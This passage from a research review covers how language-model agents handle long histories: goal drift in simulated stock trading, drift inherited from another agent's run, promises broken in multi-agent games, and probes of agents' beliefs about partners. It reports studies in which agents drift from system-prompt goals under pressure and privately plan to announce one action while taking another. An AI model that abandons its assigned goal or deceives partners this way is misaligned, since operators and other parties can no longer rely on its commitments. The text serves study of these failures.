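Longer profit phases led to more drift, possibly because they put more text between the system prompt and the agent's decisions. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original text, then applied the usual pressure. This kept the system prompt as far away as before but removed the record of the agent seeking profit.

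The drift mostly disappeared. All scores were substantially lower than in the original test, except Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for inaction, and longer filler raised scores only slightly. Distance alone therefore can't explain most of the drift, at least for profit phases of up to 32 steps, the longest tested.

The result doesn't show that length is harmless in general. Thousands of copies of one token are unusually easy to ignore, and the small models that Du and colleagues tested lost more accuracy with essays as filler than with blank spaces. Meaningful text about an unrelated subject might have weakened the goal more. The filler also removed the agent's earlier strategy, so it no longer had to break a habit of buying high-emission stocks.

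Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were imitating patterns in their own context. In a further test, they kept the user messages from the profit phase but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters, so the context showed the agent answering every message with nonsense. An agent that copied this pattern would fail to call its tools and get the worst possible score.

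Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The result also shows something narrower than goal drift, because an agent that copies nonsense has stopped working rather than adopted a rival goal.

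They also swapped the models' histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had played. Claude had never bought the wrong stocks after its own profit phase, but it bought some after GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences weren't significant either, and a large gap between the models remained.

Imitation would still explain a difference between the tests. Agents with strong prompts hardly drifted in 30 steps under pressure alone, while goal switching caused drift in fewer steps. In the pressure test, the agent's earlier actions all served its goal, so copying them kept it working toward that goal, whereas copying them after a goal switch meant doing the wrong thing. If this is right, a long record can strengthen a commitment as well as weaken it, depending on how the agent has behaved so far.

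### Drift taken over from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3-235B. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 steps, none of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

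The newer models did much worse when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal, and then let another model continue for 10 steps with that history in its context. They scored drift at each step as

$$0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A - M}{B},$$

where $A$ is the money in stocks that serve the goal, $M$ is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and $B$ is the total budget. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to zero if the agent fully corrects its course.

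Every model continued from the same run, in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in that direction and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered. The ranking might have been different if the models had continued from another run.

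Goal switching had similar effects. The agent first minimised emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then had to maximise profit. GPT-4o mini played the emissions phase and the next ten steps before another model took over. When the emissions phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within its ten steps. The other models found the profit goal and recognised that it applied, but they carried it out only in part, putting new money into profitable stocks while keeping the low-emission ones bought earlier.

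Some of these failures may have happened because the models misunderstood the instructions. When Menon and colleagues explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including money already in stocks, GPT-5 mini consistently recovered perfectly after taking over a run that had been under pressure, where before it had recovered only partly. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all.

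Most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16, and Menon and colleagues suggest that context length may contribute. But the longer history also contained more examples of green investment to imitate, and probably more green stocks to sell, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then continued from its own history after Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually did, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The old goal was no longer in the prompt, so the models that failed were either repeating the pattern of their past actions or responding to the pressure, which now also favoured profit.

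A model's obedience to its system prompt in a direct conflict is a poor predictor of its resistance to a misleading history. Menon and colleagues tested this obedience by placing a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they switched goals easily in the previous test.

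The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. Sorting a queue may be simpler than managing a portfolio, and the agent can correct the order without first selling investments it made earlier. The emergency-room tests used only five random variations each.

### Promises between agents

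Direct tests of promises over long runs are scarce. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting close to what such tests need. Its software lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. Each agent's prompt includes all powers' past orders, labels for its relationships (from enemy to ally) and a private diary. An agent that relies on its diary to remember old promises will lose any it didn't write down.

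Duffy and colleagues compared how aggressively four models (Kimi K2, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3) communicated and how reliable they were as diplomatic partners. The models behaved in characteristic ways against similar opponents, but some changed strategy dramatically against stronger ones. An agent's reliability can therefore change because of its opponents rather than the length of the game. Measuring reliability also doesn't show whether an agent that failed to send promised support forgot the promise or broke it deliberately.

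Another result suggests that agreements can restrain an agent. OpenAI's o3 led Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when the players couldn't negotiate, but by only 0.65 points when they could, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Kimi K2 may also simply have gained more from being able to negotiate.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied promises more closely, but over only ten rounds. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6, played six games about sharing costs and resources. In each round, an agent privately wrote down what it planned to do, announced an action to the others, and then acted. Comparing the three shows whether an agent that did not do what it announced had already planned not to.

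In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement in over 90 per cent of cases. In the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally, GPT-5.2 agents typically planned to announce a cheap dish and order an expensive one. The plans are text that the model generated, so they may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

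The rate of broken announcements changed over the ten rounds, in different directions. These are some of the results for groups in which all five agents used the same model:

| Model and game | Broken in first round (per cent) | Later rounds (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100 | 6 in the second round, then 12–28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Tragedy of the Commons | 95 | 41 by the end |
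| Llama 4 Maverick, Weakest Link | 72 | 10 by the end |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10 | 33–38 by the fifth round |

Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma became less reliable over time. In this game, at least one player must accept a cost or everyone loses. Forgetting can't explain the change, because the prompt for the final choice repeated the agent's own plan and announcement. A growing context can't explain it either, because the prompts carried over only a trust score and a short comment on each of the other players, so they hardly grew. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to let others volunteer. When it broke an announcement in this game, it had privately planned to do so only 4.5 per cent of the time, so it seems to have usually decided after hearing what the others would do.

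Agents sometimes help the group by breaking an announcement. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke a similar share, 96.7 per cent, and ended up with the worse outcome for the group, so counting broken announcements alone would barely distinguish the two.

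### Why forgetting and betrayal look alike

Suppose an agent promises in round 3 to cooperate in round 80, and then defects. The record would contain the same promise and defection whether the agent overlooked the promise or remembered it and decided to take the 5 points.

More rounds don't solve the problem. Let $f$ be the probability that an agent overlooks a promise, $d$ the probability that it then acts against it by chance or habit, and $b$ the probability that it breaks a promise it has taken into account. The share of broken promises is

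$$fd + (1-f)b.$$

The share of promises an agent breaks doesn't show whether it overlooked them or broke them deliberately. An agent that overlooks 60 per cent of its promises and acts against half of those will break 30 per cent, even if it never knowingly breaks one. An agent that overlooks none but deliberately breaks 30 per cent will have the same rate. Checking whether the agent gained from breaking its promises doesn't separate the two cases either, because an agent that has forgotten its promise and simply maximises its payoff will also defect when defecting benefits it.

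An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it forgot a promise or knowingly broke it. A plan to deceive a partner is fairly good evidence that the agent remembered the promise, but silence about the promise is much weaker evidence that it forgot. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models single-round games, assigning each model an announcement and then asking for its real choice in the same short prompt. The models broke the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. An AI judge read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models the majority of cases contained little or no acknowledgement that the model was going back on its word, even though the announcement would have been hard to overlook in such a short prompt.

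The researchers assigned the announcements in those games, so the results don't show that the models would break promises they had chosen to make. The prompts also told the models to maximise their own payoff and didn't ask them to keep their word. An agent with those instructions may know about a promise and treat it as irrelevant.

A reminder can distinguish forgetting a promise from deliberately breaking it better than the record can. Researchers could replay the same late decision with the promise restated next to the question. In the example above, the forgetful agent's rate of broken promises would fall from 30 per cent to zero, while the deliberate agent's would stay at 30 per cent. Real results would be less clear because a reminder also gives the promise more weight, so it might improve the behaviour of an agent that had remembered the promise all along. Researchers could also ask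 a copy of the agent, with the same context, what it had promised. A wrong answer would suggest that the agent had forgotten, but a right answer would show only that it can find the promise when asked. Shi and colleagues always included the reminder in both sets of games they ran, so their results measure how willing agents are to break their word, not how often a long record makes them forget it.

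## What agents retain of their partners' past moves

Whether an agent should trust a partner's promise, or keep its own, often depends on how the partner has behaved so far. That evidence is spread over the whole record, so the agent has to find many similar lines and combine them. Its choices don't show how well it did this, because an agent that defects against a mostly cooperative partner may have misjudged the partner, or judged it correctly and decided to exploit it. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for information about the partner's moves inside the model.

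### How a linear probe works

The experiments used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The payoffs are random, so the game usually isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner plays A with a fixed probability, regardless of the history. For most of the probing, a simple program generated the record of up to 30 rounds, including the moves attributed to the model, so the model had no earlier plan of its own to follow.

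When a transformer processes the last token of a prompt, each layer produces a vector $h$, and the model's choice of action depends on these vectors. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some fact from one of them:

$$f(h) = Wh + b.$$

To decode the partner's move in round 3, for example, researchers collect the vectors from many games in which they know that move. They fit $W$ and $b$ on some of the games and test the formula on the rest, leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the formula predicts the move better than chance in the test games, the vector contains information about the move. Researchers keep the formula simple because a more powerful one might compute the move from other information in the vector instead of reading it directly.

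Sobotka and colleagues also asked the models directly how likely the partner was to play each action. The probes were significantly more accurate than the models' answers. A model that describes its partner badly may therefore hold better information than it reports, at least when it answers without reasoning first.

Both methods did worse when the partner's behaviour depended on the situation. In one version, the prompt described two possible types of partner, and the model had to tell which one it was facing. The larger models were over 75 per cent accurate when each type had a single strategy, but under 65 per cent when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. Guessing would give 50 per cent. An agent faces a similar task when its partner cooperates in good times and defects in bad ones.

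### First, latest and middle moves

Sobotka and colleagues trained a separate probe to decode each of the partner's earlier moves from Llama 3.1 70B's vectors in round 15. They counted how many passes through the training data each probe needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. The partner's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, with probes reaching nearly perfect accuracy after about 20 passes, and the moves in the middle took the longest. This resembles the U-shape that Liu and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages.

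The prompt was very short, with the 14 earlier rounds taking about 420 tokens at 30 tokens each, so a long context can't explain the pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap between middle moves and the others widens over hundreds of rounds.

Ease of decoding is also different from recall. A probe that needs more training may still find the move. The vector captures only the model's state just before it answers, but the full record is still in the prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore attend to round 7 again, even if that round was hard to decode from the vector. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model uses a move when it chooses an action.

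Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a partner could exploit the pattern by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. They didn't test this, but an illustration with invented numbers shows how it could work. Suppose a partner cooperates in rounds 1–10, defects in rounds 11–50 and cooperates in rounds 51–60. Its true cooperation rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. If the agent gives each middle round half the weight of the others, its estimate is

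$$\frac{10 + 10}{10 + 0.5 \times 40 + 10} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%.$$

The agent judges a partner that defected two-thirds of the time to be equally likely to cooperate or defect. If each middle round counted a quarter as much as each of the other rounds, the agent would estimate a 67 per cent chance of cooperation, when the true rate is 33 per cent.

The error arises only because the partner's behaviour changed. If the partner had cooperated at random with the same probability throughout, the unequal weights would make the estimate a little noisier but still correct on average. Giving extra weight to the last ten rounds can be sensible, since they may show that the partner has changed permanently. It is much harder to justify giving rounds 1–10 more weight than rounds 11–50, which are more recent and more numerous.

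### Beliefs that change too little

An agent also has to revise its view of a partner after each new move. Bayes' rule gives the right size of revision when the agent knows how each type of partner behaves. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, a partner of type 1 plays A with probability 0.28, and a partner of type 2 plays A with probability 0.63. After the partner plays action $a_t$ in round $t$, the log-odds that it is type 1 should change by

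$$\Lambda_t = \ln\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that each type plays that action. If the partner plays A, the change is $\ln(0.28/0.63)$, or −0.81. An agent that had thought the two types equally likely should now give type 1 a probability of 31 per cent.

The actual change in the model's belief $b$, whether decoded by a probe or stated by the model, is

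$$\Delta_t = \ln\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \ln\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)}.$$

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) for round $t$ is the correlation between the actual and the correct changes across many games:

$$\mathrm{BCC}_t = \rho(\Delta_t, \Lambda_t).$$

A BCC of 1 means the beliefs always change in proportion to the evidence, and a BCC of 0 means the changes have no linear relation to it. Correlation ignores scale, so an agent that always made half the correct change would still have a BCC of 1. For this reason, Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a line to the two sets of changes. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they are half as large as they should be.

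The BCC of the internal beliefs started well above that of the stated beliefs but fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama 3.1 70B, the slope began near 1 and fell below 1, so the model increasingly under-reacted to new moves. The stated beliefs also became less coherent over time. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, the BCC of the internal beliefs halved by the third turn.

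An agent should normally change its mind less with each new move as it sees more of them and grows more confident. Log-odds already account for this, so it doesn't explain the result. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that its partner is type 1, an A should lower that figure only to 89 per cent, but the change in log-odds is still −0.81. If the partner's strategy is fixed, a given move should change the log-odds by the same amount in round 15 as in round 1.

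Under-reaction makes an agent slow to correct a mistaken view. Starting from 95 per cent confidence in type 1, an agent that updates correctly needs four A moves in a row before it considers type 2 more likely. An agent that updates half as much on each move needs eight.

The decline could have occurred even if the models remembered every earlier move. A model might track the share of rounds in which its partner played A, but not the number of rounds it is based on. One more move shifts the share a lot in round 2 and very little in round 20, so the model's beliefs would change less and less. This explanation is only an inference, but it would fit the falling slope and the short prompts.

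Sobotka and colleagues couldn't probe closed models, so they asked three of them (GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to state their beliefs. These beliefs also became less coherent, though more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering.

### Information that doesn't reach the action

A model can have a good estimate of its partner and still choose badly. Sobotka and colleagues calculated which action would score highest given each model's internal belief, and found that playing it would have scored higher than the model's own choices in about 95 per cent of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34.4 per cent of the way from random to optimal play, although acting on its internal belief would have been nearly optimal.

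They also pushed the model towards believing that its partner played a particular strategy, by adding the direction found by the probe to the model's vectors. In about 70 per cent of trials, its choices moved closer to those it made when the partner really did play that way. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the beliefs influence its choices, but weakly. The probe may capture only part of what the model uses to choose, in which case the experiment would underestimate this influence.

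Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90 per cent when it was the better action, but was much less decisive when B was better. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt didn't remove the preference. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where "A" means cooperate, this bias could look like a built-in preference for cooperation, so researchers need to vary the labels before attributing one to a model.

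GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model tested this way, did better. In games with two actions, it could have earned more by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5 per cent of cases, but in games with three actions the figure was 28.1 per cent.

### What one misreading can start

Even a strategy that needs only the partner's last move can go wrong if the agent sometimes misreads that move. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each misread the other's last move 1 per cent of the time. Over 100 rounds they make about 200 readings between them. If the errors are independent, the chance that neither player ever misreads a move is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent.

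A single error has lasting effects. Here player 1 misreads player 2's cooperation in round 10 as a defection, and neither player makes another mistake:

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 11 | Defects (because of the misreading) | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 12 | Cooperates | Defects (copying round 11) | 0, 5 |
| 13 | Defects (copying round 12) | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
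| 14 | Cooperates | Defects (copying round 13) | 0, 5 |

The players keep taking turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round instead of 3. Only another misreading can end the cycle. With a 1 per cent error rate for each player, the next misreading comes after about 50 rounds on average. It is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both players defecting, which earns them 1 point each per round.

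An accidental defection can set off a run of mutual defections, which Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) call a "death spiral" in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Their tournaments included generous tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy that cooperates after a defection 10 per cent of the time. If both players in the example used it, the cycle would last about 10 rounds on average instead of 50.

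Both agents followed the same strategy throughout, and player 1 misread one line. A researcher who saw only the moves in the table might conclude that both had become less cooperative. The misreading led to real defections from round 11 onwards, so an agent that rereads the whole record in round 60 would find good reason to distrust its partner.

### Which strategies depend on old moves

A long record should do less harm to strategies that need only the last move than to those that need older ones. This is an inference from the evidence on position and length, and no one has measured it directly. Throughout the run, the last move stays near the end of the prompt, where most of the models in the *HELMET* tests used text best. An agent following grim trigger, however, has to check every earlier move, and each round adds more.

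If an agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading each line, a tit-for-tat player reads the one move it needs correctly 99 per cent of the time in any round. In round 70, a grim-trigger player has to check 69 moves, and its chance of reading them all correctly is $0.99^{69}$, or 50 per cent. If its partner has always cooperated, it has an even chance of seeing a defection that never happened. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a model that goes through the record line by line might make far fewer of them.

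Grim trigger also has an advantage, because one defection in a record of steady cooperation is the only line that differs, so it should be easier to notice than a defection in a mixed record. A defection in the first round should be even easier to notice, judging from the probes of Llama 3.1.

Debts and reputations probably demand more of an agent's memory. To repay a favour, an agent has to find out which round it received the favour in, who gave it, and whether it has already repaid it. It can't get any of this from the partner's last move. A reputation summarises a partner's whole record, so it is open to the kind of error in the 60-round example.

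### How the record presents the moves

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way past moves are presented matters in a 10-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They showed each agent the earlier rounds either as a table or as sentences, with or without a list of statistics that included each player's cooperation rate and total points. Two copies of the same model played each other, with 30 runs per condition.

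GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 percentage points less often when it read the history of moves as sentences than when it read it as a table. Adding statistics raised its cooperation rate by 1.8 points with sentences and lowered it by 1.3 points with the table. The presentation of the history had no statistically significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2. But the largest difference for Gemini was 13.8 points, so 30 runs may have been too few to detect a real effect.

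All these effects are small compared with the effect of reformatting the agent's character description. When Ye and colleagues changed it from plain sentences to a bulleted list with much the same content, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. An experiment that compares short and long histories therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt identical, because a change of wording could easily outweigh the effect of length.

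The game may also have given the agents little to remember. When two copies cooperate almost all the time, nearly every line of the record is the same, so a table adds little to the sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played four scripted partners: tit-for-tat, random play, always cooperate and always defect. Against them, adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation rate by an average of 11.4 points, compared with 2.3 points against its own copy. The average counts increases and decreases alike, so chance differences also add to it. Still, statistics seem to affect this model more when its partners differ.

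Ten rounds are too few to show whether statistics help in a long run, where counting is harder. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 was much worse at answering questions about the number of actions and points when the prompt didn't give the totals. With a correct cooperation rate, the agent in the 60-round example could correct its error, and a grim-trigger player could check whether its partner had ever defected. But the rate wouldn't show that the partner has cooperated in each of the last ten rounds.

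### Several partners at once

An agent with several partners also has to keep track of who did what. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, every player loses its remaining units with a probability that the researchers vary. The prompt lists every player's past contributions but not the total, so an agent that wants the total has to add them up.

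In one set of games, each model played with five scripted partners that all followed the same rule. The table gives the average number of units the model paid per game, and how many of them it paid after the outcome was settled, meaning that the pool had already reached 120 or could no longer do so:

| Model | Total paid when partners always pay 0 | Of which after settlement | Total paid when partners always pay 4 | Of which after settlement |
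|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

With either kind of partner, the most profitable choice is to pay nothing from the start, and no model did so in any of 500 games. But the first three models almost completely stopped paying once payment was pointless, usually after round 6, when the record contained 36 contributions. These models must have used the record, because nothing else in the prompt indicated what kind of partners they had. The task was fairly easy, though, since all five partners behaved identically in every round, so it doesn't show that the models could keep track of five partners with different histories.

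For every model except Grok, the kind of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in the amount paid. For Grok it explained only 3 per cent, while Grok's own opening move explained 74 per cent across all its games with scripted partners. Grok opened with 4 units in about half its games and 2 in the rest, before it had any information about its partners, and then mostly repeated that amount. It therefore seems to have relied more on its own past moves than on its partners', much as the trading agents continued earlier patterns of investment.

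Qwen3-235B made a different mistake. When its partners always paid 2 units, it usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, and the group missed the target by exactly 2 units in 47 of 50 games. It may have added up the pool wrongly or expected to gain by defecting in the last round. Its answers to separate questions suggest that poor memory isn't the only possible cause. In them, it always rated paying nothing and missing the target as worth more on average than paying a fair share and reaching it, even when missing the target carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything.

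Correct answers didn't guarantee sensible play. When six copies of the same model played together, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always identified which of the two options was worth more at low and high risk, yet they paid about 20 units in both cases. Huynh and colleagues point out that a very cautious player might do the same. Researchers testing memory could therefore miss a failure to act on correct answers if they only question an agent, or mistake that failure for forgetting if they only look at its moves.

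Giving an agent a separate history for each partner could make it easier to tell partners apart. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes a simulation in which each agent meets many others and receives such a history for each one nearby. Each entry gives the time, both agents' choices and the agent's own payoff. The program keeps a partner's history after that partner moves out of range, so an agent can recognise a past defector when it returns.

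These histories list the most recent encounter first, whereas Sobotka and colleagues' prompts began with the oldest round. Showing a model the same moves in both orders would help explain why the partner's first move was so easy to decode. If the move listed first were easier to decode in both orders, its position would be the cause, but if round 1 were easier wherever it appeared, the model would be giving special weight to how the relationship began.

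## Why a late change of strategy can look like learning

A model that stops acting on a long record and a model that is learning about its partner may both change their moves gradually, over dozens of rounds, and can produce the same curve of cooperation rates. The clearest known case is Llama 2, a model from 2023, which Fontana and colleagues saw return to cooperation as it played a partner that always defected.

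### What could explain Llama 2's return to cooperation

Fontana and colleagues chose this partner because defection is the only sensible reply to it. Once the model has seen enough rounds to recognise the pattern, cooperation is an error whatever the model's values. They ran the test to choose a history length for their other experiments. For each length, they averaged the cooperation rate over the last ten rounds of a 100-round game, and lengths of about ten rounds gave the expected steady defection.

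The prompt makes some simple explanations for Llama 2's return to cooperation unlikely. It gave totals for the rounds shown, including how often each player had chosen each action. In round 61 of a game with the full history, these totals showed that Llama 2's partner had cooperated 0 times and defected 60 times, so Llama 2 didn't have to count. Copying its own recent moves may have sped up the return but wouldn't have started it, since Llama 2 had just settled into defection. The announced end of the game was a reason to defect, not to cooperate. A player might sensibly cooperate once or twice to see whether its partner responds, but not for fifty rounds without a response.

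Fontana and colleagues' explanation needs both a built-in preference for cooperation and trouble using long prompts. The preference alone can't explain the change, because it was presumably just as strong when the model saw only ten rounds and kept defecting. Trouble using long prompts doesn't by itself explain why the model erred towards cooperation.

This explanation was not tested separately. Llama 3 kept defecting with the full history, but it may have lacked the bias towards cooperation, read long prompts better, or both. GPT-3.5 took much longer to move towards defection and levelled off at about 20 per cent cooperation with either history length, a steady error that did not grow with the record.

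No one seems to have published a rerun of this test with models from 2025 or 2026. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that history length does affect newer open-weight models, but its agents played copies of themselves, so the partner's behaviour changed along with the agent's.

### Knowing the history without acting on it

Fontana and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the prompt by asking them questions instead of requesting a move. The questions covered the rules, particular rounds ("Which action did player A play in round 5?") and totals. The models answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

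These averages probably don't hide a sharp drop in accuracy late in the game. In each round the researchers asked about every earlier round, so about three-quarters of the questions on particular rounds were asked in the second half of a game. If every question counts equally, a model that scored 80 per cent overall must have scored at least 73 per cent in the second half. But the questions were asked in only three games, all against a partner that played at random. Nobody asked Llama 2 about its always-defecting partner during the rounds in which Llama 2 cooperated, so we can say only that it probably could have answered.

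Even if it could, choosing a move is a different task. A question about round 5 identifies the line the model needs to find. To choose well, the model has to work out for itself which parts of the record matter, predict the partner's next move and compare the payoffs. The required answer format also put the action before the reason, so the model chose before it had written any reasoning. Du and colleagues' small models had a similar problem: they recited the evidence perfectly and still got the answer wrong.

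Models also fail to act on their own correct reasoning when the record is short. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, choose 50 times among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to work out which button a standard algorithm would choose, and then to press that one. The algorithm favours buttons that have given high rewards or that the player has rarely tried. The model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87 per cent of the time. Even then, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried.

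In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that saw no history. The agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Each prompt showed only the current grid and whether the agent had the key. In three failures they describe, the agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. When the agent reasoned before acting, the estimated loss from ignoring its own information fell by about two-fifths. That estimate is rough because it depends on a model of the agent's preferences that predicted only 45 per cent of its actions in unfamiliar positions.

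A gap between knowing and doing is therefore a sign of long-context degradation only if it widens as the record grows. This seems to have happened with Llama 2, which acted on its partner's defections in round 10 but ignored them in round 60.

Repeating the relevant fact to the model may not help it use that fact well. When Sobotka and colleagues decoded a model's belief about its partner and wrote it into the prompt, the model's choices changed considerably, but it didn't consistently earn more.

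*STOCKTAKE* (2026) points out that some benchmarks compare an agent with an ideal player who has information the agent never sees, so the shortfall combines what the agent didn't know with what it knew but didn't use. Separating the two requires an ideal player with exactly the agent's information. If the agent sees ten rounds of history, the ideal player should see only those ten.

### A model with evidence and a default

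A simple model shows how fading use of the record can pass for a change of attitude. The numbers are invented and don't come from Llama 2's results. Suppose that in each round the agent follows the evidence about its partner with probability $r$, and otherwise follows its default behaviour. If the evidence leads it to cooperate with probability $e$ and the default with probability $d$, its cooperation rate is

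$$p = re + (1-r)d.$$

Now let $r$ fall steadily from 0.95 in round 10 to 0.40 in round 100, while the partner's strategy and the agent's default stay the same. These are the resulting cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Evidence favours | Default cooperation rate | Round 10 | Round 40 | Round 70 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting ($e=0$) | 90 | 4.5 | 21 | 37.5 | 54 |
| Cooperating ($e=1$) | 10 | 95.5 | 79 | 62.5 | 46 |
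| Defecting ($e=0$) | 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Cooperating ($e=1$) | 90 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 95.8 | 94 |

When an agent has a cooperative default and its partner always defects, its cooperation rate rises smoothly from 4.5 to 54 per cent, which a researcher could easily describe as growing trust. When the agent has an uncooperative default and its partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating is the better strategy, but the agent's defection rate rises from 4.5 to 54 per cent, which looks like growing exploitation. The agent has learned nothing in either case. When the default agrees with the evidence, the same fall in $r$ changes the cooperation rate by only 5.5 points, so a researcher could miss the degradation.

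Real models have very different defaults. A model's choice in the first round is a fair guide to its default, because there is no history yet. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of first rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 2.7 per cent in every round. If these models all made less use of a long record and fell back on their defaults, the Claude models could seem to become more trusting and GPT-5 Nano more ruthless. However, nobody has measured their defaults after 500 rounds of history, and they might be different by then.

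A single cooperation rate can't reveal $r$. A rate of 54 per cent against a defector fits $r=0.4$ with $d=0.9$, but it also fits $r=0.1$ with $d=0.6$. Testing the agent with a second partner solves this. Let $p_C$ be its cooperation rate when the evidence favours cooperating, and $p_D$ its rate when the evidence favours defecting. Then

$$p_C - p_D = \big(r + (1-r)d\big) - (1-r)d = r.$$

In round 100 of the example, the agent with the cooperative default cooperates 94 per cent of the time with one partner and 54 per cent with the other, a difference of 40 percentage points. This difference should grow if the agent is learning about its partners and shrink if it is becoming less able to use the record. The calculation assumes that the agent follows the evidence equally often with both partners, which may not hold if one partner's record is easier to read.

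The second partner is hardly necessary for Llama 2. After round 50, Llama 2 always cooperated with a partner that always defected, so it couldn't have cooperated more with anyone else. In the model, $r$ had fallen to zero and the default was to cooperate every time, which is more extreme than any case in the table.

The formula leaves out the influence of the agent's own past actions. Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent action in 96 per cent of cases and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. Gemma 2 27B did so in only 14 per cent of cases and became less certain. A small model may therefore keep repeating an early action where a larger one returns to its default.

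### Growing trust and forgiveness

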